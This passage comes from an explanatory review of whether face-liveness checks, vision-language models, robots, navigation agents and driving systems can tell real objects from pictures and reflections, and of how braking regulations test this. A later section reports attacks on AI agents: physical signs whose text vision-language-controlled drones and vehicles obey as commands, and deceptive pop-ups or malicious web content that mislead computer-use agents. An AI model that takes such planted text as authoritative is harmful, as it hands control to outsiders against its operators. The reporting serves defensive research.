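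The first two rows are the most relevant to cars. Error rates rose for every algorithm when zooming in removed the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Four algorithms had missed nothing with the edges visible. One of them fell out of the top ten after the zoom, so it missed at least about 6%. It presumably relied on the surroundings, which are a sensible cue when available, but a large billboard or a bus filling the view may have no visible edge near the figure.

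Combining algorithms helped much more with some attacks than with others. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four strong algorithms, the share of type 1 attacks missed fell from 7% for the best single algorithm to 0.4%. For type 4 it fell only from 13% to 10%. The four algorithms evidently shared more of their mistakes on type 4 than on type 1. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because NIST chose the four partly for their results on the same images.

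Video also reduced errors for many algorithms, though not all. One missed 9% of attacks in still images and 3% in video, while another's miss rate rose from 1% to 4%. With only 79 attack videos, that increase amounts to two or three extra misses.

*FATE*, a set of NIST slides (Hanaoka, 2025), still lists PAD among the agency's face benchmarks, but NIST doesn't seem to have published a second round of results. In the newer RIVR results, eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for not rejecting real people, but only one met the standard for catching attacks. Biometric Update identifies that system as Paravision's, which accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected less than 0.5% of real people.

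Paravision's chief product officer said the results showed that passive PAD was no longer weaker than active PAD, but they show this only for Paravision's own product. Three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for catching attacks. One of those three accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of real people. Active checks also take longer. The active system that met every minimum standard averaged 23 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's. According to Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, DHS plans tougher datasets for the second round and will name the companies in the third.

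### New phones, dark rooms and unfamiliar masks

PAD software often does well on new images from the dataset it trained on and much worse on a different dataset. *DINOFAS* (2026) attributes the drop to changes in cameras, lighting, image quality, surroundings and the objects used in the attacks. It argues that training software only to answer "real or fake" makes it more likely to rely on traces of particular attacks and quirks of the dataset. If every fake in the training data appeared on the same tablet, for example, the software could score well by recognising that tablet. Researchers therefore keep creating test sets with unfamiliar attacks, such as the one in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025).

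These systems can also reject real faces when conditions are unfamiliar. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on images of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of real people, and the researchers counted a system as successful if it rejected fewer than 3% on its worst phone. Seven of the nine succeeded in office lighting with staff helping, four when an app took the picture automatically, and only one in dim light.

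The worst failures depended on the phone as well as the light. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of the same people photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22. A developer who had tested only with the Samsung would have missed most of the problem.

The study measured only how many real people the systems rejected, so it doesn't show whether dim light also helps attackers. Dim light could help them indirectly. Howard and colleagues point out that if rejected customers complain, a company may loosen the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks in good light as well.

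### What cars and robots could borrow

Training on explicit negatives is the easiest practice for carmakers to copy. PAD datasets give real faces and pictures of faces opposite labels, whereas some driving datasets label a poster as a person or leave it out of training. The results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that carmakers would need many kinds of picture, photographed with many cameras. Otherwise a detector might learn to reject only the posters in its training set.

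Carmakers could also report two error rates, one for pictures treated as real people and one for real people dismissed as pictures, with separate figures for prints, screens and reflections. For accidents, it makes sense to average those figures, weighted by how often cars encounter each kind of picture. The worst figure matters most for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for the kind of picture the system handles worst.

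Dedicated sensors transfer less completely to cars. A phone's depth sensor only has to work at arm's length, on a face that its owner is holding still in the middle of the frame. A car's sensors have to distinguish a real person from a picture at 50 metres, when the person may be half hidden and unaware of the car. A car also can't use tests that require cooperation, such as blinking on request.

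The error rates of presentation attack detection (PAD) are tolerable because a face recognition system can ask for a second attempt. If it rejects 3% of real people and the two attempts are independent, only 0.09% fail both. In practice the figure is higher, because the conditions that caused the first failure, such as a dark room, may not have changed. A second attempt would also raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to about 2%. Still, a real customer who is rejected usually faces only a short delay.

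If a filter on a car's detections rejects a real person, the car may fail to brake for them. By the earlier calculation, such a filter could wrongly reject at most about one real person in 19,000. A system that rejected 0.5% of real people, which would be a good result in RIVR, would reject nearly 100 times too many.

In NIST's test, an algorithm that failed to process an image counted as having detected an attack, because a bank using face recognition can safely refuse entry until it has better evidence. But a car that can't tell whether a figure in its lane is real should treat it as real.

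Many robots can handle uncertain detections more easily than cars can. A robot arm that can't determine whether a bottle is real can usually stop without endangering anyone, and if its camera is on the arm, it can move to the side and take another image.

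## Do vision-language models know a picture from the thing it shows?

A robot's software could also use a vision-language model to check whether the bottle is real. Such a model takes images and text as input and produces text, so unlike an ordinary detector, it can describe what it is shown as either "a bottle" or "a poster of a bottle". How reliably it produces the right description depends partly on the captions it was trained on.

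### What captions teach

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and captions on the web, and many later models use image networks trained in a similar way. It has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training compares each image with all the captions in a batch and rewards the model for placing the image closest to its own caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

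$$L_i=-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count.

When a model is trained to match a painting of a horse with its caption, and the other captions in the batch describe cakes and bridges, the word "horse" is enough to identify the right one. Recognizing that the image is a painting helps almost not at all. It helps more if another caption describes a real horse and the painting's own caption mentions that it is a painting, but people often leave that out. Someone who posts a photograph of a bronze horse can expect readers to see that it is bronze, and may write only "the horse outside the town hall". Models can therefore learn the difference between an object and a depiction of it from captions, but not consistently.

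In 2021, OpenAI researchers found units inside CLIP that responded to the same concept in several forms. One responded to a person in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". Cross-depiction benchmarks reward this kind of recognition. The researchers also stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The label named an iPod rather than depicting one, but the mistake is similar to stopping for a stop sign printed on a shirt, because CLIP treated a reference to an object as evidence that the object was there. These results don't show how current models respond to labels.

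### A direction from real to look-alike

CLIP's embeddings might still contain information about whether something is real, even if its answers don't use it. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested this with a dataset called RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"). They gathered about 500 images of real objects and 700 of look-alikes by hand from public image collections and search engines. The images cover 16 categories, including cats, snakes, cars and houses.

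The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and accidental resemblances, such as a random pattern that looks like a cat, so not all of them are depictions. Cohen and colleagues varied the materials, colours, viewpoints and lighting so that no simple cue would distinguish the look-alikes from real objects. The alligator statues, for example, come in several colours. The study doesn't list photographic posters among its look-alikes, though they are much harder to tell from real objects than drawings are.

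The researchers first compared each image with two sentences, such as "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", and chose whichever was closer in CLIP's embedding space. The best pair of sentences classified 81% of images correctly. When they replaced the first sentence with only the category name, such as "cat", accuracy fell to 58%. About 58% of the images were look-alikes, so always answering "look-alike" would have done about as well.

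They then looked for a direction in the embedding space that leads from real objects to look-alikes. For each category $k$, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes and subtracted the average for the real objects:

$$\mathbf d_k=\bar{\mathbf e}_{\text{look-alike},k}-\bar{\mathbf e}_{\text{real},k}$$

The direction tested on each category was the average of these differences over the other 15 categories. The direction tested on horses, for example, used no images of horses.

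A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers:

| Category | Average for real | Average for look-alikes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| Dogs | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.4) |

The average difference is (0, 0.4). Averaging cancels out what is specific to cats or dogs and leaves what the look-alikes have in common. So an image of a horse with a high second number is probably a look-alike too. CLIP's embeddings have 512 numbers, but the calculation is the same.

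The direction alone classified 88% of images correctly, more than any pair of sentences had. Shifting the best pair of sentences along the direction raised its accuracy from 81% to 89%, and a single shifted sentence reached about 95%. CLIP's embeddings therefore contained information about the difference that ordinary prompts had not extracted. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the study reports results for the best threshold or shift size the researchers found. They also tested only one version of CLIP.

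The direction also improved image searches. The researchers searched Conceptual 12M, a collection of about 12 million web images, and paid online workers to judge the top five results. When the query was only the name of a category, 23% of the results showed the real thing. Shifting the query towards "real" raised this share to 78%. When the query was "a photo of a real" followed by the name, the shift raised the share from 66% to 83%.

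The evidence on captions consists of four examples. When the researchers shifted the embedding of one image towards "look-alike", the captioning model wrote "This is a sculpture of a spider". When they shifted it the other way, the model wrote "Close up of a jumping spider". A large enough shift also made the model describe a real cat as ceramic. Shifting the embedding can therefore introduce errors into captions as well as correct them, so software that used this method to improve accuracy would first have to determine whether the object was real.

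### When a correct caption counts as an error

CHAIR, a 2018 measure of object hallucination, can penalize a model for correctly writing "a poster of a horse". Object hallucination means describing an object that isn't in the image. CHAIR checks the object words in a caption against the objects that people have marked or described in the image. If nobody has listed the horse on the poster, CHAIR counts "horse" as a hallucination. A model that wrote only "a horse" would get the same penalty, so the score gives developers no reason to prefer the correct description.

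In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (October 2026), Hsu, Kirtane and Huang proposed separating whether a caption presents an object as being there from whether it really is. "A horse by the fence" presents a horse as being there, while "a poster of a horse" names it only as something in a picture, which they call a depictive mention. Captions can also name an object to give a purpose ("a bench for people to sit on"), to deny that it is there, or to suggest that it might be. Under their proposal, an object should count as a hallucination only if the caption presents it as being there and it isn't.

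The researchers collected 25,497 mentions of objects from captions by five openly available models. CHAIR counted between 36% and 52% of the depictive mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. It probably counted many of the others as correct because people had marked the pictured object as present or named it in their own captions.

A newer measure, THRONE, uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies that an object exists. It was much better than CHAIR at recognising when a caption said an object was absent, but worse at handling mentions of depicted objects, counting 58% to 66% of them as hallucinations. So using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if its instructions don't distinguish naming an object from presenting it as real.

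Depictions, purposes, denials and guesses together made up 28% to 37% of what CHAIR counted as hallucinations in the four newer models, compared with about 2% in LLaVA-1.5, an older model. The newer models hallucinated less and used more of these phrases, so the flaw in CHAIR affects the scores of better models more.

Hallucination detectors have a similar problem. For the newer models, detectors trained in the usual way flagged 41% to 77% of depictive mentions. Adding examples of all four kinds of phrase to the training data reduced the average to between 8% and 15%, but without the depictive examples it was 26% to 39%.

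Two other detectors, which measure how well a word matches the image, flagged only 2% to 22%. This makes sense, because a printed dog looks like a dog. For the same reason, they would probably miss the error if a model described the printed dog as a real one.

Hsu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how each caption used a word, without showing it the image. The study therefore shows how measures treat a phrase such as "a picture of a dog", but not whether the model was right to call the dog a picture.

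### Asked, unasked and applied

Suppose a living room contains a cushion with a dog printed on it. A model might correctly answer "printed" when asked whether the dog is real or printed, but write "a dog on a sofa" when asked to describe the room. Or it might describe the cushion correctly and still answer "one" when asked how many dogs are in the room. Identifying a picture when asked, identifying it unasked, and not counting what it shows as present are separate abilities. A robot needs the third because it acts on what the model reports as present.

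Changing the wording of a question can change a model's answer about the same image. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) reports that two current models often gave the illusory answer when asked how a figure looked, but the correct one when asked what was physically true. The images were classic illusions, not pictures of objects, and the models may simply have learned how people describe such figures. Still, a wrong answer to one question doesn't prove that a model lacks the information to answer another.

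Models can still make mistakes when asked to tell real objects from depictions. *Advancing the Understanding and Evaluation of AR-Generated Scenes* (2025) tested older models on augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of a real place. The models often recognised virtual objects that were poorly drawn or floated in mid-air, but missed realistic ones. When the researchers placed virtual sneakers next to a real pair, one model classified the real pair as virtual. A test should therefore count both kinds of error, as face recognition tests do.

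Testing whether a model identifies a picture without being asked is harder, because a question about pictures reveals the answer. Researchers could ask for an ordinary description of a scene and count how often the model mentions that an object is only a picture. The captions that Hsu and colleagues collected contain 2,180 mentions of objects as depictions, so models do this without being asked at least sometimes. But the study didn't count how many pictures the models described as real objects, so it gives no success rate.

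### Posters and mirrors in scenes

Researchers have tested the third ability more often. In *MVI-Bench*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about pairs of similar images, one of which contained something misleading. One of the six categories tested whether models confused an object with a photograph or painting of it. The best of 18 models in that category, GPT-4.1, correctly answered 75% of the questions about misleading images and 81% of those about their ordinary counterparts. People scored 98% on the misleading images.

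These scores are out of date, because all the models are from 2025 or earlier. The test set was also unusually hard, since the researchers had removed many of the pairs that two small models could solve. Each category had only about 100 pairs, so a gap of five percentage points between models is about five images.

Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for pictures from 50% to 73%, but lowered the score of SAIL-VL2, a smaller open model, from 64% to 55%. Chen and colleagues found that during long reasoning, models sometimes relied more on their own earlier text than on the image. If a model has described a man on a poster as "the man by the door", it may build on that mistake instead of checking the image again.

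More recent models still have trouble with mirrors. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models on 546 photographs containing mirrors or glass. In one photograph, five cats are visible but only four exist, because one appears both directly and in a mirror. The researchers asked the models how many cats were visible, how many were real, how many were reflections, and how many appeared both ways.

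In 13.4% of cases, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, correctly answered every question about a given kind of object in a photograph. People did so in 96% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. This measure is strict because each case included about seven questions. If the answers were independent, a model that got 75% of individual questions right would get all seven right about 13% of the time.

The models also made larger errors when counting physical objects than when counting appearances. GPT-6 Astra's average error was 25% for appearances, equivalent to answering "five" when there are four cats, and 38% for physical objects. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, sharper images raised the share of cases with every answer correct only until the longer side of the image reached 1,024 pixels.

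Asking that model all the questions about an object together raised the share from 7.4% to 24%. A question about reflections may have prompted it to account for them when counting the cats. If so, the model had some of the ability it needed but didn't apply it when the questions were asked separately. But its answers about which cats were reflections became slightly worse, so the improvement may have come mainly from making the counts consistent with each other.

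Lu and colleagues studied mirrors and glass, but not posters or screens. A model that ignored everything inside a frame would do better with posters and worse with mirrors, because a reflected cat exists but a printed one may not.

### From recognising a reflection to choosing an action

Vision-language models can reason incorrectly about a mirror even when they are shown where it is. In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,011 images of reflective scenes with the mirrors marked. In one task, the models had to say whether an object was visible directly, in a reflection or both. A model scored a point only if it answered three related questions about the object correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so for 37% of objects, compared with 12% for random guessing and 85% to 92% for people.

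Other tasks asked what a robot might need to know:

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Random guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the camera's user reach the object? | 67% | 33% | 92–94% |
| What is the best next movement? | 40% | 17% | 92–95% |
| Would moving this way risk a collision? | 60% | 33% | 90–92% |

In a further comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, marking the mirrors raised the overall score only from 30.3% to 31.3%. Adding depth measurements to the unmarked images lowered the model's score for collision risk from 53% to 36%, close to chance. The depth camera often gave a distance to the reflected object instead of to the mirror, and the model seems to have relied on it.

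Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, compared how models answer questions with how they plan actions, using 904 misleading photographs of everyday scenes. In one photograph, the surface of the milk in an upright mug looks like the bottom of an upside-down mug. When the researchers asked a model to put a straw in the mug, the model planned to turn the mug over first, which would have spilled the milk.

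They then tried a prompt that told models to inspect the visual evidence, work out how the objects were related and infer the physical state before answering:

| Model | True or false | Open questions | Action plans | Action plans with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 63.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 39.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 43.9% | 54.2% |

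All three models did worse at planning than at answering questions, so a correct answer about a scene does not guarantee a suitable plan. The prompt helped all three, which suggests they had not been using all the evidence they could extract from the image. The planning scores are rough because there were only 107 tasks. A Gemini model drafted the questions, which people then checked, but it also judged the open answers and plans. Its involvement may have favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash.

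Confusion between flat and solid things is only one of the five causes of error in this benchmark, so the table doesn't give a success rate for pictures alone. Every photograph in the benchmark is also misleading in some way, so the scores can't show whether the prompt would make a model more likely to mistake a real object in an ordinary scene for a picture. A robot that made this mistake could ignore a bottle that is really there.

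## Do robots and software agents act on pictures as if they were real?

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and reach for a bottle that exists only on a screen. *PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, March 2025) reports the most direct test of this. The researchers had trained a two-armed robot to pick up laundry detergent from a moving conveyor belt and pack it into a box. They then put a screen showing a photograph of the detergent on the belt. A person beside the belt could easily see that it was a screen, but from the camera above, the photograph looked much like real detergent.

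The robot ran a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model extended to output robot movements. Li and colleagues compared several such models. When the robot ran OpenVLA or DexVLA, which use ordinary colour images, it tried to grasp the photograph, and with DexVLA it kept trying. It did not reach for the photograph when it ran PointVLA, which also receives a three-dimensional cloud of points from a depth-sensing camera.

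The comparison with DexVLA is more informative, because PointVLA is DexVLA with the point data added. Li and colleagues left most of the network that generates movements unchanged and trained five small extra blocks to feed in the points. The added data therefore probably explains why the two models' results differed.

PointVLA's developers were testing their own system, however, with one product on one screen. With real detergent, PointVLA finished the whole packing task in 2 of 11 attempts, and in 2 others it didn't complete the first step. A model that sometimes fails to pick up real detergent might leave a photograph alone without having recognized it as a photograph.

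Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GP3*, guarded against this in a similar test six months later. Their robot had learned to pick up a crumpled paper ball from a desk and throw it away. They replaced the ball with a flat print that looked identical from the front camera. Their model, GP3, left the print alone, then picked up a real ball when they put one back. A single-camera version of GP3 reached for the print, as did two rival models with the same three cameras as GP3.

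GP3 has no depth sensor. During training, its image network learned to work out distances by comparing several colour images. The single-camera version's mistake suggests that GP3 needed more than one view, and the rivals' mistakes suggest that extra views don't help a model that hasn't learned to compare them. This team, too, was testing its own system. Neither team reports in writing how many times it ran its test, so both results are better read as demonstrations than as error rates.

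### Why a robot keeps reaching

Vision-language-action models learn largely by imitating demonstrations. In the packing demonstrations, whenever detergent appeared in the camera image, there was presumably real detergent on the belt, and the right response was to grasp it. A model could imitate those movements perfectly without learning to tell detergent from a photograph of it.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained models to pick up bread lying on foam 3 millimetres thick, then replaced the foam with a piece 52 millimetres thick. The models that used only colour images tried to grasp the bread at its old height and pushed down on it, while PointVLA adjusted. The colour-only models seem to have learned which movement goes with the sight of bread, without measuring where the bread was.

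*Spatial Forcing* (2025) looked for distance information inside such models. The researchers froze a model and trained a small network to turn its internal description of an image into a depth map. For a model trained only on flat images, the depth maps had no meaningful spatial structure. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes limited depth perception as typical of these models and recommends training them on data from depth cameras, lidar or several cameras.

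A robot arm also has a source of evidence that a car lacks, because it can try to pick the object up. Suppose a robot starts out 99% sure that the detergent is real, succeeds in 80% of its attempts to grasp real detergent, and never succeeds with a picture. If attempts are independent, the odds that the detergent is real after $n$ failures are

$$99\times 0.2^{\,n}$$

to 1. They fall from 99 to 19.8 after one failure, 4.0 after two and 0.8 after three, at which point a picture is the likelier explanation. DexVLA's repeated attempts suggest that it made no use of this evidence. Even a simple limit on failed grasps would have ended the loop, though the robot would then sometimes give up on real detergent.

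Depth sensing can fail on glass. In *StereoPolicy* (2026), a glass cup partly or completely disappeared from depth videos and point clouds while a robot was lifting it. The paper's system, which uses two colour cameras, did better than the alternatives tested but hung up the glass cup in only 3 of 20 trials. A robot that took missing depth as proof that an object was only a picture would not try to pick up a real glass cup that was missing from its depth data.

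### Newer robots and mirrors

In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested much newer systems, using mirrors instead of photographs (*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*). They ran five systems on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks, first without mirrors and then with one upright mirror, two upright mirrors or a mirrored tabletop. Four of the systems were specialised robot models. The fifth was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which controlled the robot by calling movement tools and checking the camera images between calls.

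| System | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |

Success fell in every case, but reflections caused only part of the fall. An upright mirror is also an obstacle and an unfamiliar sight, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the systems with plain panels of the same size. Their paired results imply these success rates:

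| System and setup | Nothing added | Plain panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the drop in performance also occurred when a plain panel took the mirror's place. Reflections mattered much more with two mirrors, where they lowered performance beyond the panels' effect by a further 19 percentage points for WALL-OSS and 33 for Awomo-0.5. Liu and colleagues emphasise that at least half of the failures that occurred with mirrors but not panels involved no contact with either. Collisions therefore don't explain those failures, but Liu and colleagues say only that the behaviour is consistent with the robot reaching for a reflection.

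Although the mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, VPP2's success on three tasks that involved grasping fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of attempts, it closed its gripper on nothing and lifted, which it had never done on the ordinary table. This is strong evidence that VPP2 misjudged where the objects were, but an unfamiliar table without reflections might have confused it too, and the researchers didn't test one.

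Two other models, π0.5 and FastWAM, had similar trouble on a real robot arm. π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% to 52.5% beside an upright mirror and to 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's fell from 60% to 30% and 10%, respectively. Each figure comes from 40 trials.

GPT-6 Astra lost the least, even though it touched the mirrors in 85% of its attempts when there were two. It seems to have learned from the contact. In a separate test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block away from its mirror reflection, which touched the block in the image. Astra often changed direction after hitting the mirror, and it separated the block from its reflection in all 15 attempts. In one arrangement, VPP2 hit the mirror about 12 times per attempt and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

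Training robots to ignore reflections would make them worse at finding objects they can see only in a mirror. In another test, a panel hid the blocks and cups from the main camera, which could see them only in a mirror. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 rarely touched the real cups and never completed the task. Astra reached the cups every time but completed the task in at most one attempt in five, whether or not the instructions mentioned the mirror. The cameras on the robot's wrists could see some of the objects directly, so Astra may have reached the cups without relying much on the reflections.

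### Looking for a bed and finding a painting

A household robot may have to find an object before picking it up. Researchers usually test this in simulations built from scans of real homes. The agent receives the name of an object, such as "bed", searches the rooms and stops at what it identifies as a match. Stopping at the wrong thing ends the attempt, so a painting of a bed could cause a failure.

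At least one recent system, *MarvisNav* (2026), instructs its vision-language model not to count an object as the target if it appears only in a painting, photograph, wallpaper or screen. The model chooses the route, but separate detection software also looks for the target. That software isn't given the rule, so it could still accept a bed in a painting.

False detections caused 58% to 65% of MarvisNav's failures on three sets of tests. The published figures don't separate mistakes caused by pictures from others, such as confusing a sofa with a bed. Some of the false detections were errors in the tests, as when the agent reached a real chair that nobody had labelled. *Decide Before You Move* (2026) reports that another system stopped at an object it had mistaken for the target in 72 of 600 attempts. These made up 40% of its failures, but the share caused by pictures is again unknown.

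Mirrors have caused such failures. *Agent-Centric Relation Graph for Object Visual Navigation* (2021) describes an agent that saw its target and a clear path to it in a mirror and kept moving towards the glass.

Many of these agents carry depth cameras, which would distinguish most paintings of furniture from real furniture. A bed extends about two metres into the room, while a framed picture extends only a few centimetres. This difference is far larger than the one between a person leaning on a bus and a person printed on it. But the agents often use depth only to build a map and plan a path. If the detector mistakes a painting of a bed for a real one, the agent uses the depth reading to map a bed where the painting hangs.

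Agents can do better if they move closer before deciding whether a detection is correct. In *CLOSER*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when a detector reports the target. If it answers "uncertain", the agent approaches and collects more views. Adding this step to existing systems raised their success rates by 3.6 percentage points on average. As with posters, the detectors were often so confident in their mistakes that a higher confidence threshold would not help.

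CLOSER's main difficulty was lookalike furniture, and its approach may work less well on pictures. During training, a view counted as insufficient if the object was too small in the image, partly hidden or too far away. A large, clear photograph of a bed, viewed from nearby, has none of these problems. The model might still recognise it as a photograph, but if it didn't, it would have little reason to look again from the side.

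### Driving models and written instructions

Some driving systems also use vision-language-action models. They have an advantage over the packing robot because they can learn from recordings of people driving. Human drivers pass thousands of posters without braking, so the recordings contain many examples of the right response to a picture. However, they contain few or no examples of a wall painted to look like a road.

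Yang and colleagues found a gap between models' answers and their plans, so a driving model built on a vision-language model might correctly describe a man on the side of a bus as part of an advert and still brake for him. A useful test would therefore record both the model's description of the man and whether the car planned to slow down.

These models can also read, which creates a risk that ordinary detectors don't have. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) describes a robot that read signs to find its way through buildings. It often mistook posters for directional signs or room labels and wasted time reading them. Incorrect detections made up a third of the main causes of failure in its real-world tests.

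A robot that follows text it sees can cause worse problems than one that only wastes time on it. Burbano and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that drones, driving models and a small robotic vehicle controlled by vision-language models could take text on a physical sign as an instruction. The sign is real and the model reads it correctly, but the model wrongly treats whoever wrote it as having the authority to direct the robot.

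A robot can't ignore all writing, because some signs apply to it. A delivery robot should obey "Road closed" on an official barrier but not on a poster for a film of that name. It could accept changes to its task only through a secure connection to its operator, and use signs only as information about where it may go. It would still need to judge which signs are official, using their position, a map or something like the printed codes proposed in *bAdvertisement*.

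### When everything on the screen is a picture

Software agents that operate computers often work from screenshots, where a working "Save" button and a picture of one in a help article are the same kind of pixels. Both are flat, so depth can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know which program put each one on the screen and on whose behalf.

A web page normally identifies a working button as a button and a screenshot as an image, so an agent that can read the page's structure can often tell them apart. This check fails when a program draws its entire interface as one image, or when the agent sees another computer through a remote connection. A page's author can also give an element a misleading label.

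Position also helps distinguish real browser controls from pictures of them. A browser displays the site's address outside the area that the page controls, so an address bar inside the page is part of the page's content. Criminals have used fake address bars to make a fake login window look like a separate browser window. Unlike a real window, the fake one can't move beyond the edge of the page.

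Even when a button works, the agent may be wrong to press it. Advertisers can put real buttons in their adverts, and clicking them does something other than what the user asked for. In that respect they are like the real traffic lights carried by a lorry.

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, exposed agents to deceptive pop-ups in two standard test environments. The agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and their success at the original tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't solve the problem, and neither did labelling the pop-ups as adverts, which gave the agents a written clue to where they came from.

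Those agents are two years old, and developers have since added defences. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that malicious content had misled its browser agent in 23.6% of test cases without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Many of these attacks used written instructions rather than fake controls, so the figures aren't comparable with the 86%. Both results come from deliberate attacks on agents that newer models have replaced, so they don't show how often an ordinary advert or screenshot would mislead a current agent.

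As with grasping, an agent can test whether a button is real by acting and then checking the result. If it clicks "Save" and the file doesn't change, it may have clicked on a picture. But this is safe only when a mistake does no harm. An agent can't safely test a payment button by pressing it, so it should first find out where the button came from or ask the user.

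## Do safety tests and regulations cover the problem?

Two regulations set most of the rules for automatic emergency braking. The United States issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in 2024, while European countries, Japan and others use UN Regulation 152 to approve new cars. Both limit needless braking, but neither tests how a car responds to a picture, a reflection or a projection.

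### A steel plate and a gap between two cars

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US government's online text of FMVSS 127, sets out two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. A car that automatically braked at 0.2 g for two seconds would lose about 14 km/h and still pass.

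The metal plate mainly tests radar, because metal reflects radar strongly. The gap tests whether the car can detect that the obstacles are beside its path. Neither test requires the camera software to distinguish real objects from depictions.

The test conditions also keep most pictures away. The route can't pass under overhead signs, and no other vehicle or stationary object may be within 7.4 metres of the car's path unless the test calls for it. Testers working in the dark can't drive towards a low moon. That rule is probably meant to avoid glare, but it also excludes something one Tesla mistook for a traffic light. These conditions make results repeatable, but a car that brakes for bus adverts could still pass every test.

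The pedestrian tests limit how a carmaker can reduce false alarms. In one test, a mannequin stands in the car's path with its back to the car and its legs still, and the car must avoid touching it when approaching at up to 55 km/h. Software that ignored every figure with motionless legs would fail this test.

Beyond these tests, the main protection is the law on defects. When carmakers warned that the rule would increase false braking, NHTSA replied that false braking is a defect issue if it creates an unreasonable risk, and that manufacturers must work out what counts as a false positive. The agency was discussing cars that follow each other closely, but the same principle would apply to braking for a billboard. But a defect investigation usually starts only after drivers have complained.

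Carmakers don't have to comply with FMVSS 127 until September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying that date to September 2031, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Its preliminary tests had found that 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and its dangers, which could make public figures that carmakers have mostly kept private. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The carmakers' trade association asked a court to review the rule in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road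 Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

### Four scenarios with real obstacles

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) set a broader duty, requiring a system to avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. *UN Regulation No. 152 Revision 1* (2021) changed this to situations with no risk of an imminent collision. Either wording covers a car that brakes for a picture of a van.

The manufacturer has to explain how its system avoids false reactions in four scenarios:

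- The car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming car that is waiting to turn.
- The car ahead slows down and turns off the road.
- The road curves, and a stationary car, pedestrian dummy or bicycle dummy stands just outside the bend, behind a guard rail.
- A sign in the middle of the lane announces roadworks, and the car changes lane to avoid it.

All the obstacles in these scenarios are solid, so the car is right to detect them. The scenarios test whether the car can predict that it won't hit them, which is a different skill from recognising that a detected person is a picture printed on a bus.

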